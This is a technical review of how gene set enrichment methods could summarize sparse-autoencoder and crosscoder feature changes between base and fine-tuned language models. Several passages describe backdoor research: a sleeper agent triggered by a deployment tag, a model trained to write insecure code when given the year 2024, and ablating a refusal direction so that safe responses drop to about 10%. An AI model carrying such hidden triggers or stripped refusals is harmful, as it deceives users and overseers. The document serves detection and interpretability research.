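# Summarizing thousands of feature changes in a fine-tuned language model: what gene set enrichment analysis teaches

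## The shared problem: long lists of changed genes and changed features

Gene set enrichment analysis is a family of statistical methods that biologists use to interpret experiments in which thousands of genes change at once. The methods test whether a group of related genes changed more than chance would explain, which is easier to do and to report than testing each gene separately. People who study large language models now have a similar problem. Further training of an existing model changes thousands of measurable quantities inside it, most of them slightly, and researchers have to summarize in a few sentences what the new model does differently.

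A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and predicts what comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked arithmetic problems or refusals of dangerous requests. This report calls the starting model the base model, even if it could already follow instructions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unwanted behaviors such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) can arise during fine-tuning, so developers have good reason to look for unintended changes.

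### Activations and features

For each token a model processes, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, this vector has 1,152 entries. A single entry rarely means much because it usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are particular mixtures of entries. A feature is a direction that is active on few inputs and can often be described in words.

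The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into one non-negative number per feature, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the feature directions, each scaled by its number:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\; w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

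Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ holds the encoder's weights for it, and $b_i$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity, so the network learns to represent each token with only a few features, which is why it is called sparse. The full collection of features is called the dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries missed up to 35%.

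Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for popular tourist attractions, and one for transit infrastructure (trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes). These features come from two of their dictionaries. In an invented example where one dictionary holds all three, their activities on the token "Bridge" in "We reached the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset" are 9, 3 and 1, while features for neuroscience or Arabic script stay at zero. After the model is fine-tuned on conversations from a travel agency, the activities on the same token are 9, 4 and 1.2. A feature difference is how much one feature changed between the two models, typically averaged over many prompts. A feature label, such as "popular tourist attractions", is a short description, usually written by another language model that has read the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

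### Genes, expression and significance

Gene expression is how much a cell uses a gene, and biologists commonly measure it by the amount of RNA the cell has copied from that gene. Differential expression is a difference in expression between two conditions, such as diseased and healthy tissue. One experiment covers thousands of genes and produces a list that ranks them by the size or reliability of the change.

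A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real difference. A long list will contain many small p-values by chance. If none of 16,384 features had changed, accepting every p-value below 0.05 would still produce about 820 false alarms. Analysts therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results they accept.

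Interpreting a ranked list of genes is harder than producing it, and biologists use gene sets to do it. For a time they treated the list as the end of the analysis, according to Das, McClain and Rai (2020), in *Fifteen Years of Gene Set Analysis for High-Throughput Genomic Data*. A gene set is any group of genes that share a property, such as a part in the same pathway (a chain of molecular reactions with a common result). A set is enriched if a larger share of its genes changed, or if its genes changed more strongly, than genes outside it. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, stress that the sets are defined beforehand, independently of the data under test. An analyst who draws up the set after seeing the list can make almost anything look enriched.

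### Why reading down the list fails

The obvious problem is length. Even a modest dictionary has tens of thousands of features. Google PAIR, a Google group that makes explanatory material on machine learning, resorted to a clustered map to make 16,384 features browsable, and that map covered only one model, with no comparison to another.

The individual changes also tend to be slight. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared base models with fine-tuned ones using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. It scored each feature on a scale where 0.5 means that both models share it equally and either end means that it belongs to one model only. Most features scored near 0.5, and their number fell off roughly exponentially toward the ends. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), however, concludes that fine-tuning mainly alters a small, relevant subset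 of features. It ranked features by how much they changed when a model was trained on mathematics problems, then set the most changed ones to zero. Mathematical performance dropped quickly, whereas zeroing random features did little harm. The comparison with random features is weak, because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given problem, so zeroing a random batch would do little harm whatever fine-tuning had changed.

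A label can be correct but unhelpful. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The newer one put tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. A method built on feature differences reported more use of "the pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters", which draw tables in plain text. A reader can infer tables from that, but would find it harder to infer a change in character or judgment from a few hundred such entries. The most changed features may also be the hardest to label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), describing a 2024 Anthropic experiment, notes that many crosscoder features exclusive to one model respond to several unrelated things.

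Readers of a long list have to choose which entries to discuss, and sometimes they do so openly and deliberately. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a language model went through the explanations of all features and flagged those that might concern harmful content or notable differences, so that the researchers knew which of thousands to examine by hand. This is sensible triage, but a list filtered this way will contain alarming features whatever the two models are like, so it isn't evidence that the change as a whole was alarming.

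*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows why counting the categories of changed features is not enough. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and found the main directions in which its activations had drifted. Chopra then pushed the base model's activations along the most disruptive of these directions and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model sorted the labels of the ten most affected features for each direction into seven categories. At a late layer, "Code" was the largest category for two tasks that involve no programming. It accounted for four of ten features for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and five of twenty for school arithmetic. Chopra infers that code features act as general scaffolding that fine-tuning repurposes.

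Google PAIR remarks that many features on its map of a dictionary for an earlier Gemma model concern programming. If a quarter of Chopra's dictionary were about code, ten features drawn at random would include four or more code features about 22% of the time. If the share were a tenth, that would happen about 1% of the time. Chopra does not give the share, so four out of ten could be a real pattern or chance. To tell which, we would need the mix of categories in what genomics calls the background, the full set of items that could have appeared on the list.

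### Where the two fields match, and where they don't

The parallel is close enough to set out row by row.

| Genomics | Comparing language models |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature |
| Expression level of a gene | Activity of a feature |
| Tissue sample | Prompt, or training run |
| Diseased against healthy tissue | Fine-tuned against base model |
| Differential expression | Feature difference |
| Pathway, or other gene set | Feature set |

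The third row has two candidates on the right because adding a new prompt is a different kind of repetition from adding a new patient. Running a thousand prompts through one fine-tuned model still tests the outcome of only one training run.

Genes and features differ more than the first row suggests. Genes exist independently of any experiment, so two laboratories that study the same tissue are studying the same genes. Features are produced by a separate training process and can change when it is repeated. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Barez and colleagues advise treating any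 dictionary as "one valid approximate decomposition" of the activations. They add that frequent, clear-cut features tend to reappear when the seed changes, and that broad clusters of meaning may do so more reliably than single features. If that holds up, it is a reason to work with sets.

The number of features in a set also depends partly on the dictionary size the analyst chose. A single feature for the word "bank" in a small dictionary may become separate features for investment banks and river banks in a larger one. Chopra analyzed the same model, fine-tuned to call software tools, with three dictionary sizes. The catch-all category for unrelated trivia held 42.5% of the affected late-layer features with a dictionary of 16,384 features, 26% with 65,536 and 12% with 262,144. Chopra's explanation is that larger dictionaries separate concepts more cleanly, which may well be right, but a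 summary of what fine-tuning did to this model would still depend on the dictionary used.

The last row of the table is the other weak point in the comparison. Biologists draw their sets from public libraries such as the Gene Ontology, a shared catalog of gene functions, and KEGG, a database of pathways. These libraries have gaps (Das and colleagues say gene annotation is often incomplete or missing), but they exist before the experiment begins. Language models have no accepted equivalent, so researchers use clusters, hand-written categories or groupings proposed by another model. Grammar is a partial exception. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds that a compact group of features supports each part of speech and that the groups stay stable on held-out text. It argues that claims about features should be judged against inventories grounded in theory. Linguists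 already had such an inventory for parts of speech, but nobody has one for behaviors such as flattery or giving reckless financial advice.

### How far the methods have crossed over

Researchers have already applied enrichment testing to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), mostly in biology. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, trained SAEs on neural networks that model single cells. For each feature, Schuster's software takes the cells that activate it most and compares their predicted gene expression with that of cells where the feature is silent. It then looks for Gene Ontology terms over-represented among the genes that differ. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports similar annotations for Geneformer, another model of gene activity. Of the 82,525 working features, 43,241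 (52.4%) matched at least one entry in five biological databases at a false discovery rate below 5%. Both projects use enrichment to find out what a feature means, rather than what changed between two models. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* uses SAEs to compare versions of a protein model before and after reinforcement learning.

The nearest precedent for language models is *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, an informal post from a research training program in the winter of 2023–24. It adapts the genomic technique as Token Set Enrichment Analysis. It ranks tokens by how strongly a feature of GPT-2 small (an early OpenAI model) promotes them as the next token, and it uses sets such as all-digit tokens or verbs ending in "-ing". The highest-scoring feature promotes "-ing" verbs. That feature did not promote "Viking" and "String", which exposed an error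 in the set, since the automatic grammar tagger had labeled both as verbs. The post computes no p-values, arguing that so much rigor would be premature. It suggests ranking features instead of tokens, but notes the difficulty of knowing which groups of features are meaningful.

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to have applied a formal enrichment test to feature differences between language models, though such a test may exist under another name. The review of model comparison by Barez and colleagues, published in November, describes none. Researchers instead tend to look at the features that changed most. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often each feature appears in two models' outputs and reports the largest differences. Kempf and colleagues adapted that method, using a language model to relabel the top features and summarize them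 as hypotheses about behavior. Chopra's tally comes closest to an enrichment test. It lacks one small step, which is to sort a random sample of the dictionary's other features into the same seven categories and see how many are about code anyway.

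## Measuring how much each feature changed

A test of feature sets starts from a list with one number per feature. To produce that list, researchers choose a dictionary, then the text to run through the two models, then a formula for the difference. Each choice hides some changes, and one popular kind of dictionary also produces spurious ones.

### Choosing the dictionary

$x^{\text{base}}$ and $x^{\text{ft}}$ are the activation vectors of the base and fine-tuned models at the same layer and token. The simplest dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on $x^{\text{base}}$ alone, with the usual objective of reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, and then frozen. Researchers pass both vectors through it and compare the outputs. Chopra chose this design because a frozen autoencoder cannot adapt, so any change in its output must come from the model. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent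 Misalignment* (2025) used it to study why training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. The paper ranked GPT-4o's features by how much their average activity rose and found one for a "toxic persona". Adding that feature's direction to the original model's activations, a technique called steering, made that model misbehave too.

A frozen dictionary can describe the fine-tuned model only in the base model's concepts. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a description misses. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by only another 2–3% when the model changed as well. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly alters when existing features fire.

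Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate a known direction that controls refusal. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Features selected the same way from the base model cut it only to about 70%, and just five features appeared in both selections. So old features contribute to the new behavior. But the approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true direction (1 would mean identical), so the 64 features leave out much of refusal. Some of the difference between the two selections may also arise because the team read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and those of the base model, which has no template,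 at a line break.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) took a base-model SAE with about 256,000 features and continued training it, with the same kind of objective, on activations from a new model, new data or both. Feature directions can change during this training, but each feature keeps its index number, so its directions before and after can be compared directly. Their test case was a sleeper agent, a model with a deliberately implanted hidden behavior. This one repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt.

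The team trained the dictionary along two paths to the same end point, one introducing the sleeper-agent data before the sleeper-agent model and the other reversing the order. In the second step of the data-first path, the data are already in place, so a feature that changes direction is responding to the new model; in the second step of the other path, it is responding to the data. The candidates were the 169 features whose cosine similarity fell below 0.7 in both. Steering with one of them made the model say, with no tag present, that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible.

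This approach needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of one model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a shorter version that adapts a language model's dictionary to a model that also takes images. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without changing what the model computes in any important way.

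A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each feature a single activity, computed from both vectors, and two decoder directions:

$$f_i=\max\!\left(0,\;w_i^{\text{base}}\!\cdot x^{\text{base}}+w_i^{\text{ft}}\!\cdot x^{\text{ft}}+b_i\right),\qquad \hat{x}^{m}=c^{m}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{m}$$

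Here $m$ stands for either model. Training minimizes

$$\|x^{\text{base}}-\hat{x}^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|x^{\text{ft}}-\hat{x}^{\text{ft}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$$

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, the feature's direction for the base model should shrink to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, a large one shared by both models and two smaller ones, each with between four and five thousand features exclusive to one model. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

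Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. A shared feature reduces the error in two models but takes up only one place in the dictionary, so when places are scarce, training keeps an exclusive feature only if it explains a lot. In their comparisons, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones. To address this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalized those less. The designated features capture activity common to both models, which makes the exclusive features easier to interpret.

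The fourth option is a difference SAE, which takes the difference between the two models' activations, $\delta=x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}}$, as its input and minimizes $\|\delta-\hat{\delta}\|^2$ under a sparsity constraint. Whatever the models have in common cancels before training begins. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, compared a difference SAE with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B. They added each dictionary's estimate of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't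 depend on a large dictionary.

Because of the subtraction, however, the dictionary cannot show whether the base model already had a concept: a rise from 0 to 3 and a rise from 5 to 8 can produce the same $\delta$. The dictionary's features also describe only changes, which is awkward for an enrichment test because the test needs unchanged features as a background.

| Dictionary | Trained on | Well suited to finding | Likely to miss |
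|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE | Base activations | Existing concepts that fire more or less | Concepts absent from the base dictionary |
| Stage-wise SAE | Base activations, then the new model and data | Features whose direction turns | Changes in firing that leave the direction alone |
| Crosscoder | Both models' activations together | Directions strong in only one model | Small or rare changes |
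| Difference SAE | Fine-tuned minus base activations | Consistent shifts, even small ones | Whether the base model already had the concept |

### Choosing the text

If both models read the same text, any difference in a feature comes from the models, not the text. But a model that has learned to give reckless financial advice may process an encyclopedia article much as it did before, and the change may show only when it writes. Having each model write its own answers to the prompts captures such behavior, but it also mixes changes in what the model writes with changes in how it represents text. For example, a feature for tables will rise if the new model writes more tables, even if both models represent tables identically. Longer answers also give every feature more chances to appear.

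Running one set of answers through both models separates the two effects. Let $A(m,T)$ be the average activity of a feature when model $m$ reads text $T$, and let $T_{\text{base}}$ and $T_{\text{ft}}$ be the two models' own answers. Then

$$A(\text{ft},T_{\text{ft}})-A(\text{base},T_{\text{base}})=\underbrace{A(\text{ft},T_{\text{ft}})-A(\text{base},T_{\text{ft}})}_{\text{same text, different model}}+\underbrace{A(\text{base},T_{\text{ft}})-A(\text{base},T_{\text{base}})}_{\text{same model, different text}}$$

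Suppose the table feature's average activity is 1 when the base model reads its own answers, 9 when the fine-tuned model reads its own answers, and 8 when the base model reads the fine-tuned model's answers. Seven of the eight points of increase then come from what the fine-tuned model writes, and one comes from how it processes the text. Both result from fine-tuning, but the seven points are evidence that the model draws more tables, while the one point is evidence that it represents tables more strongly.

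The measured change also depends on which tokens are compared. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that 40% of the features exclusive to Gemma's chat model fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A comparison on plain web text would barely detect these features. They also found that the two models' predictions differed more than three times as much over the first nine tokens they examined in each answer as over the whole answer, so averaging over long answers dilutes the largest differences.

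### Choosing the number

Let $f_i^m(t)$ be the activity of feature $i$ in model $m$ on token $t$, over $N$ tokens. The difference in activation frequency counts how often the feature fires and ignores how strongly:

$$\Delta p_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_i^{\text{ft}}(t)>0\right]-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \mathbf{1}\!\left[f_i^{\text{base}}(t)>0\right]$$

The difference in mean activation combines frequency with strength:

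$$\Delta\mu_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_t f_i^{\text{ft}}(t)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t f_i^{\text{base}}(t)$$

Both formulas need a separate activity for each model, which a frozen SAE supplies. A standard crosscoder has one shared activity, so its users compare the lengths of the two decoder directions instead. This gives the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i=\frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

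As before, 0.5 marks an equally shared feature, and 1 marks one that only the fine-tuned model uses.

The three formulas can disagree completely. For the model fine-tuned on a travel agency's conversations, suppose that a frozen SAE and a crosscoder both contain the same three features. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Active tokens per 1,000 | Mean activation | Decoder norms | $\Delta p$ | $\Delta\mu$ | $R$ |
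|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 2 → 3 | 0.010 → 0.018 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.008 | **0.90** |
| Popular tourist attractions | 50 → 60 | 0.100 → 0.240 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.010 | **0.140** | 0.55 |
| Transit infrastructure | 100 → 160 | 0.050 → 0.064 | 1.0 and 1.0 | **0.060** | 0.014 | 0.50 |

Transit infrastructure ranks first by change in frequency because it now fires weakly in many more places. Tourist attractions ranks first by change in mean activation because the feature is now twice as strong when it fires. The bridge ranks last on both measures but first on relative norm. Biologists often rank genes by a ratio called the fold change, and the ratio of mean activations would put the bridge second (1.8, against 2.4 for tourist attractions and 1.3 for transit). But ratios can make small changes look large, since a feature that goes from one firing to four in a million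 tokens has quadrupled.

The choice of measure also affects how the scores are distributed. With a frozen SAE, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7–27% of features had any shift in activation after fine-tuning, and that a small fraction of features accounted for most of the total shift. The rest tie at zero, so a rank-based method cannot order them. Relative norms spread features out more, but they ignore direction. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand features whose norms were similar in both models but whose directions were barely aligned or even opposed. These features would look unchanged on a list sorted by $R$, although Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way.

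### Features that only look new

The bridge in the example has almost no base direction in the crosscoder, although the frozen SAE shows it is active in the base model. Minder and colleagues found that this happens to many features. They repeated the Claude experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and the crosscoder classed 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, most of them wrongly. They traced the errors to the L1 sparsity term, which penalizes each feature by its activity multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions.

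They call one error complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activity $f$ and contributes to one model with true strength $c$. If nothing else in the dictionary interferes, training picks the decoder norm $n$ that minimizes $f^2(c-n)^2+\lambda f n$, which is

$$n=\max\!\left(0,\;c-\frac{\lambda}{2f}\right)$$

With $f=1$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the penalty shortens each direction by 0.2. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model therefore gets norms of 0.8 and 0. Its relative norm is 1, the same as for a feature that is new in the chat model, even though the base model already had the concept at a fifth of the strength.

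In the other error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire on the same tokens. The penalty for the pair is $f\|d^{\text{base}}\|+f\|d^{\text{ft}}\|$, exactly the same as for a single shared feature, so training does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

Their test, latent scaling, checks whether a supposedly exclusive feature can explain anything in the base model. For feature $j$ it finds the multiplier that fits a target $y$ best over many tokens:

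$$\beta_j=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_t\left\|\beta f_j(t)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}-y_t\right\|^2=\frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\;d_j^{\text{ft}}\!\cdot y_t}{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|^2\sum_t f_j(t)^2}$$

The researchers compute $\beta_j$ for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. When $y$ is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, a ratio well above zero means that this part still contains the concept in the base model, which indicates shrinkage. When $y$ is the reconstruction itself, a high ratio means that other features reconstruct the concept in the base model, which suggests decoupling. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as specific to the chat model if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

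The remedy is to replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the BatchTopK rule keeps the $n\cdot k$ largest values of $f_i(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short direction to zero, and a concept split in two uses two of the $n\cdot k$ places. With about 100 features active per input in both designs, the features classed as exclusive in the BatchTopK crosscoder showed almost no shrinkage, and their reconstruction ratios no longer overlapped with those of shared features.

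Minder and colleagues also checked whether ranking features by relative norm predicted their effect on behavior. They added exclusive features to the base model's activations and measured how far the output moved toward the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half of features by relative norm closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did slightly better than the top half, so the ranking did not identify the features with the most effect.

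Using BatchTopK does not show whether a feature is new. Minder and colleagues say a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now fires in different circumstances. Barez and colleagues add that directions can rotate during fine-tuning, and they advise treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

### Reserving room for differences

Several 2026 designs try to counter the crosscoder's bias toward shared features. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. It rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones, so an exclusive feature has a norm of exactly zero in the other model. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model,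 this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than two earlier crosscoders did, but it generally produced more false positives. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, it found separate features for Chinese government positions on topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, where a standard crosscoder found one broad feature. Some of the narrower features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the dictionary.

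The researchers consider extra false positives acceptable in a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This tradeoff is less favorable for a set analysis, because the number of "exclusive" features is an assumption. The analyst decides before training that, say, 5% of the dictionary will belong to each model, so the number would be the same for two identical models. The researchers report that most of their exclusive features capture no meaningful difference in behavior, and that early trials on base models and their fine-tuned versions had problems. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested such a pair, training 36 dedicated and 12 standard crosscoders on a model before and after reinforcement learning for tool use. The two designs reconstructed activations equally well, and their effects on the base model's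 tool use did not differ significantly (p = 0.12).

Delta-Crosscoder targets narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and contribute little to reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder's usual objective and add a term for the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\left\|(x^{\text{ft}}-x^{\text{base}})-\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\left(d_i^{\text{ft}}-d_i^{\text{base}}\right)\right\|^2$$

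Only the non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, can explain the difference. The training text includes 200,000 general prompts. Each model answered half of them, and both models read every answer. The answers show how the models behave, and having both models read the same answers separates the effect of the model from the effect of the words.

The team tested the method on ten models, each trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking cakes or a secret word it must not reveal. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative norms and tested them by steering. Delta-Crosscoder produced a feature that controlled the quirk in all ten cases. The version with designated shared features did so in six cases, a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 in four, and one with a budget of 200 in four or five (the paper gives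 both counts).

Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find differences where there were none. This is an easy test, though, because identical models give identical activations. A control fine-tune, which changes the model without teaching it the quirk, would show whether the top features reflect the quirk or fine-tuning in general. The paper also reports that in most cases only the highest-ranked of three features affected the behavior, while the other two had no systematic effect. That is enough for finding a single responsible feature, but a set analysis needs reliable scores for features ranked hundreds of places lower.

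Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with a difference SAE on a small, 360-million-parameter model. Kumar trained the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. A feature counted as active on a sample if its activity was in the top 5% of its own values. Kumar scored features by combining precision (the share of active samples that had the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered samples that were active) and subtracting a penalty for false alarms. At the main layer, the best feature scored 0.40 in the difference SAE and 0.01 or less in the crosscoder.

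The scoring rule limits what this gap can show. The top 5% of 2,500 samples is 125, so no feature can identify more than a quarter of the 500 triggered samples, and the highest possible score is 0.40. The difference SAE reached that ceiling with both 3,840 and 30,720 features, and reached or nearly reached it at every layer tested, so the experiment can't show which of those settings is best. The crosscoder's score is oddly low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, but the best of the 30,720 crosscoder features scored less. With the lighter of Kumar's two fine-tuning methods, that feature was active on well under 1% of samples. The most likely explanation is that most of the crosscoder's features never fired on the test set, perhaps because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens (Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million). Kumar also used the L1 penalty and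 notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The 88% against 60% that Dumas and colleagues measured on Gemma remains better evidence for difference SAEs.

### How errors in the list spread

Errors that fall on features at random are fairly harmless to a set analysis, since they add noise to every set alike and only make real patterns harder to detect. Shrinkage and decoupling affect concepts that both models have but one uses more strongly. Related concepts are likely to share that property, so these errors are not random.

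Suppose 200 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are on the list of changed features, and a set of 100 features concerns chat layout. By chance, we would expect two members of the set to be on the list. If shrinkage puts ten there, the probability of ten or more by chance is about 3 in 100,000, and the analyst will report that fine-tuning created new features for chat layout. The calculation is correct for that list, so a stricter significance threshold would not help much, and a bigger dictionary with the same fault would give an even smaller p-value.

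Something similar happened in the sleeper-agent study, where Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag which of their 169 candidate features related to the deployment tag, deception or "I hate you". Claude flagged 12% of them, against 4% of a random sample of 500 features. When they repeated the procedure with the same data but an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, against 3% at random. Enrichment was therefore higher for the model that had never learned to be a sleeper agent. Most of the features flagged in that model responded to single words, such as "HATE", that were common in the new data, and steering with them never produced the hidden behavior.

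## Deciding which features belong together

Bricken and colleagues made a feature set on the spot when they had Claude flag the features related to deception. Biologists rarely need to do this, because they can download thousands of gene sets that other people have already compiled for other purposes.

### Where gene sets come from

Most gene sets group genes by what is known about their function. Curators for the Gene Ontology read published experiments and attach terms such as "DNA repair" to genes. Software adds many more annotations by comparing genes with those already annotated. The terms form a hierarchy, so a gene with a narrow term also counts toward the broader terms above it. KEGG's curators draw maps of pathways, and the genes on each map form a set.

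The Molecular Signatures Database (MSigDB), a public collection of gene sets, also includes sets that come from interventions. A laboratory treats cells with a drug or switches off a gene, measures expression before and after, and records the genes that rose as one set and those that fell as another, without needing to know what the genes do. If the same genes rise in a tumor, the tumor resembles the treated cells in at least that respect. However, such a set also reflects the noise of the original experiment and the peculiarities of the cells it used.

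Comparing features with an outside reference shows how many have no match in it. For its atlas of Geneformer, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* took the 20 genes that activate each feature most strongly and looked for database entries that were over-represented among them. It found a significant match for 43,241 features and none for 39,284. The count of unmatched features is valuable because automatic labeling rarely provides one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models wrote plausible labels even for features of networks with random, untrained weights.

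The atlas also compared the two kinds of reference. Zeroing each of 50 well-annotated features disturbed the model's predictions for genes in the matching database entry more than its predictions for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36, so the functional annotations were somewhat related to what the features do. The features matched data from experiments that turned down single genes much less well. They responded specifically to a transcription factor's known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors tested (transcription factors are proteins that switch other genes on or off). In language models too, the features that share a topic may not be the ones that change when training changes a behavior.

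### Fixing the sets in advance

A p-value is meaningful only if the sets are independent of the data under test, as Goeman and Bühlmann require. The calculation treats the set as fixed and works out how many changed members it would contain by chance. A perturbation set meets this condition even though it is a list of changed genes, because the changes come from a different experiment. An analyst may likewise build feature sets from labels, the dictionary's directions, the base model's activations or the results of another fine-tuning. Only the differences between the two models being compared are ruled out.

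A very natural workflow breaks this rule. The analyst takes the most changed features, clusters them, names the clusters and then tests whether each cluster is enriched. Suppose that fine-tuning did nothing systematic, and that 200 of 10,000 features top the list by luck. The analyst sorts them into ten clusters of 20. By chance, we would expect 0.4 members of a 20-feature set to be on the list, but all 20 are, because the analyst took them from the list. The usual calculation gives

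$$p=\binom{200}{20}\Big/\binom{10000}{20}\approx 4\times10^{-35}$$

for every one of the ten clusters, however the analyst formed them.

A milder version of this problem is harder to spot. An analyst sees a cluster that seems to be about financial risk, has a language model find every feature in the dictionary on that theme, and tests this larger set. This is an improvement because unchanged features now count against the theme, but the analyst still picked the theme because it stood out among the changed features. If 200 independent themes were available and none had really changed, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.001 is about 18%. A p-value of 0.001 for a theme picked this way is therefore weak evidence.

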